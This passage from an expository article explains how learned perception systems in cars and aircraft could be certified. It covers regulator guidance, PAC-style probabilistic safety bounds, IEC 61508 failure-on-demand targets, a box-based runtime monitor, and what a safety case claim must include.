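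In September, EASA (2026) presented a paper to Asia-Pacific aviation authorities describing the evidence it expects from applicants. They should define where and how the system will operate, show that their data represent those conditions, and verify generalisation and robustness. They should also test abnormal and extreme cases, link the results to the aircraft's safety assessment, and monitor the system for changes in the data after release. The effort should match the risk. The paper sets no values for $\varepsilon$ or $\delta$. A PAC bound could be part of the evidence but would not be enough alone.

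*2.3.3 Verification of the learned model*, part of the general guidance on robots and autonomous systems from the University of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy, calls for evidence covering all defined operating scenarios, from tests or from analysis of the model. It also requires test data to be separate from learning data. Pick-to-Learn breaks this rule by using the same data for both, although its theorem accounts for the reuse. A developer would have to convince an assessor that the theorem applies, whereas an assessor can easily check that data sets are separate.

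Khlaaf and Ryan also argue that the specification of a perception system is open-ended and unsuited to formal proof. This is true of a requirement such as "recognise every pedestrian". Methods that use error models or contracts avoid the problem by proving a requirement about the car's motion and treating perception statistically.

### Can a nested claim support certification?

A typical PAC result for a whole system reads "with 95% confidence, at least 99% of runs are safe". In its favour, it limits a quantity that safety engineers already use. Bensalem and colleagues define the error of a network $\mathcal N$ as

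$$G = \sum_x \mathbf 1[\mathcal N(x) \ne f(x)]\; O(x),$$

where $f(x)$ is the correct answer for input $x$ and $O(x)$ is the probability of meeting that input in operation. They point out that $G$ equals the probability of failure on demand in IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems. For systems that act only when needed, the strictest level of that standard requires a probability below $10^{-4}$. If an emergency brake had to meet it, 30,000 independent approaches without a failure would be enough at 95% confidence.

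Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that the nested claim is weaker than a guarantee that no failure occurs, or one that gives a single probability of failure. But they consider it infeasible to guarantee no failures in an uncertain environment, and they know of no practical method for producing a tight guarantee with a single probability.

An assessor may object to the 5% chance that the data are misleading. Over all possible datasets, the chance that the bound is false or the next run is unsafe could be as high as 6%. An easy fix is to require 917 clean runs instead of 299, which raises the confidence from 95% to 99.99%. Even with the 299-run test, the risk of passing a system that then fails on its next run is far below 6%, because a system that fails often will almost never pass. Whatever the true failure rate, this risk is at most 0.12%.

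The 99% safety level is a much bigger problem. If 1,000 cars each make ten runs a day, the claim allows 100 unsafe runs a day, however high the confidence. The claim is far too weak for unsupervised cars on public roads, but it could support a trial in which a safety driver can take over. The trial would supply more runs, and after 30,000 without a failure the developer could claim a failure rate below $10^{-4}$. The developer must determine what the system would have done in those runs without the driver, and must restart the count after any software update unless it can show that the update does not affect safety.

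People also disagree about what a safety claim should look like. Bensalem and colleagues describe a "binary" view, in which engineers find the exact boundary of safe operation and keep the system inside it, and a "probabilistic" view, in which they estimate how likely each outcome is. They favour the probabilistic view for complex systems with AI because the boundary is hard to find. A single safety argument can combine the two views, using a perception contract to specify which errors are tolerable and a PAC bound to limit how often the network's errors fall outside that set.

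Bensalem and colleagues propose adding a monitor to the network. It groups the network's internal values for past inputs into boxes, each marked as good or bad behaviour, and accepts a new decision only if the corresponding values fall in a good box. One PAC bound limits the error within each box, and another concerns how reliably the monitor recognises inputs that belong to the confirmed boxes. They leave combining the two bounds into one provable guarantee to future work.

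A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use, and its claim must include the conditions under which it holds. For the lane-keeping car, the claim might be: "With 95% confidence, this software version leaves the lane in at most 1% of ten-second runs on this route in dry daylight." The safety case then needs separate evidence that the test runs were independent and represent that route, and that the car will not drive itself in other conditions. The claim provides little information about the risk over an hour of driving, which contains 360 such runs.
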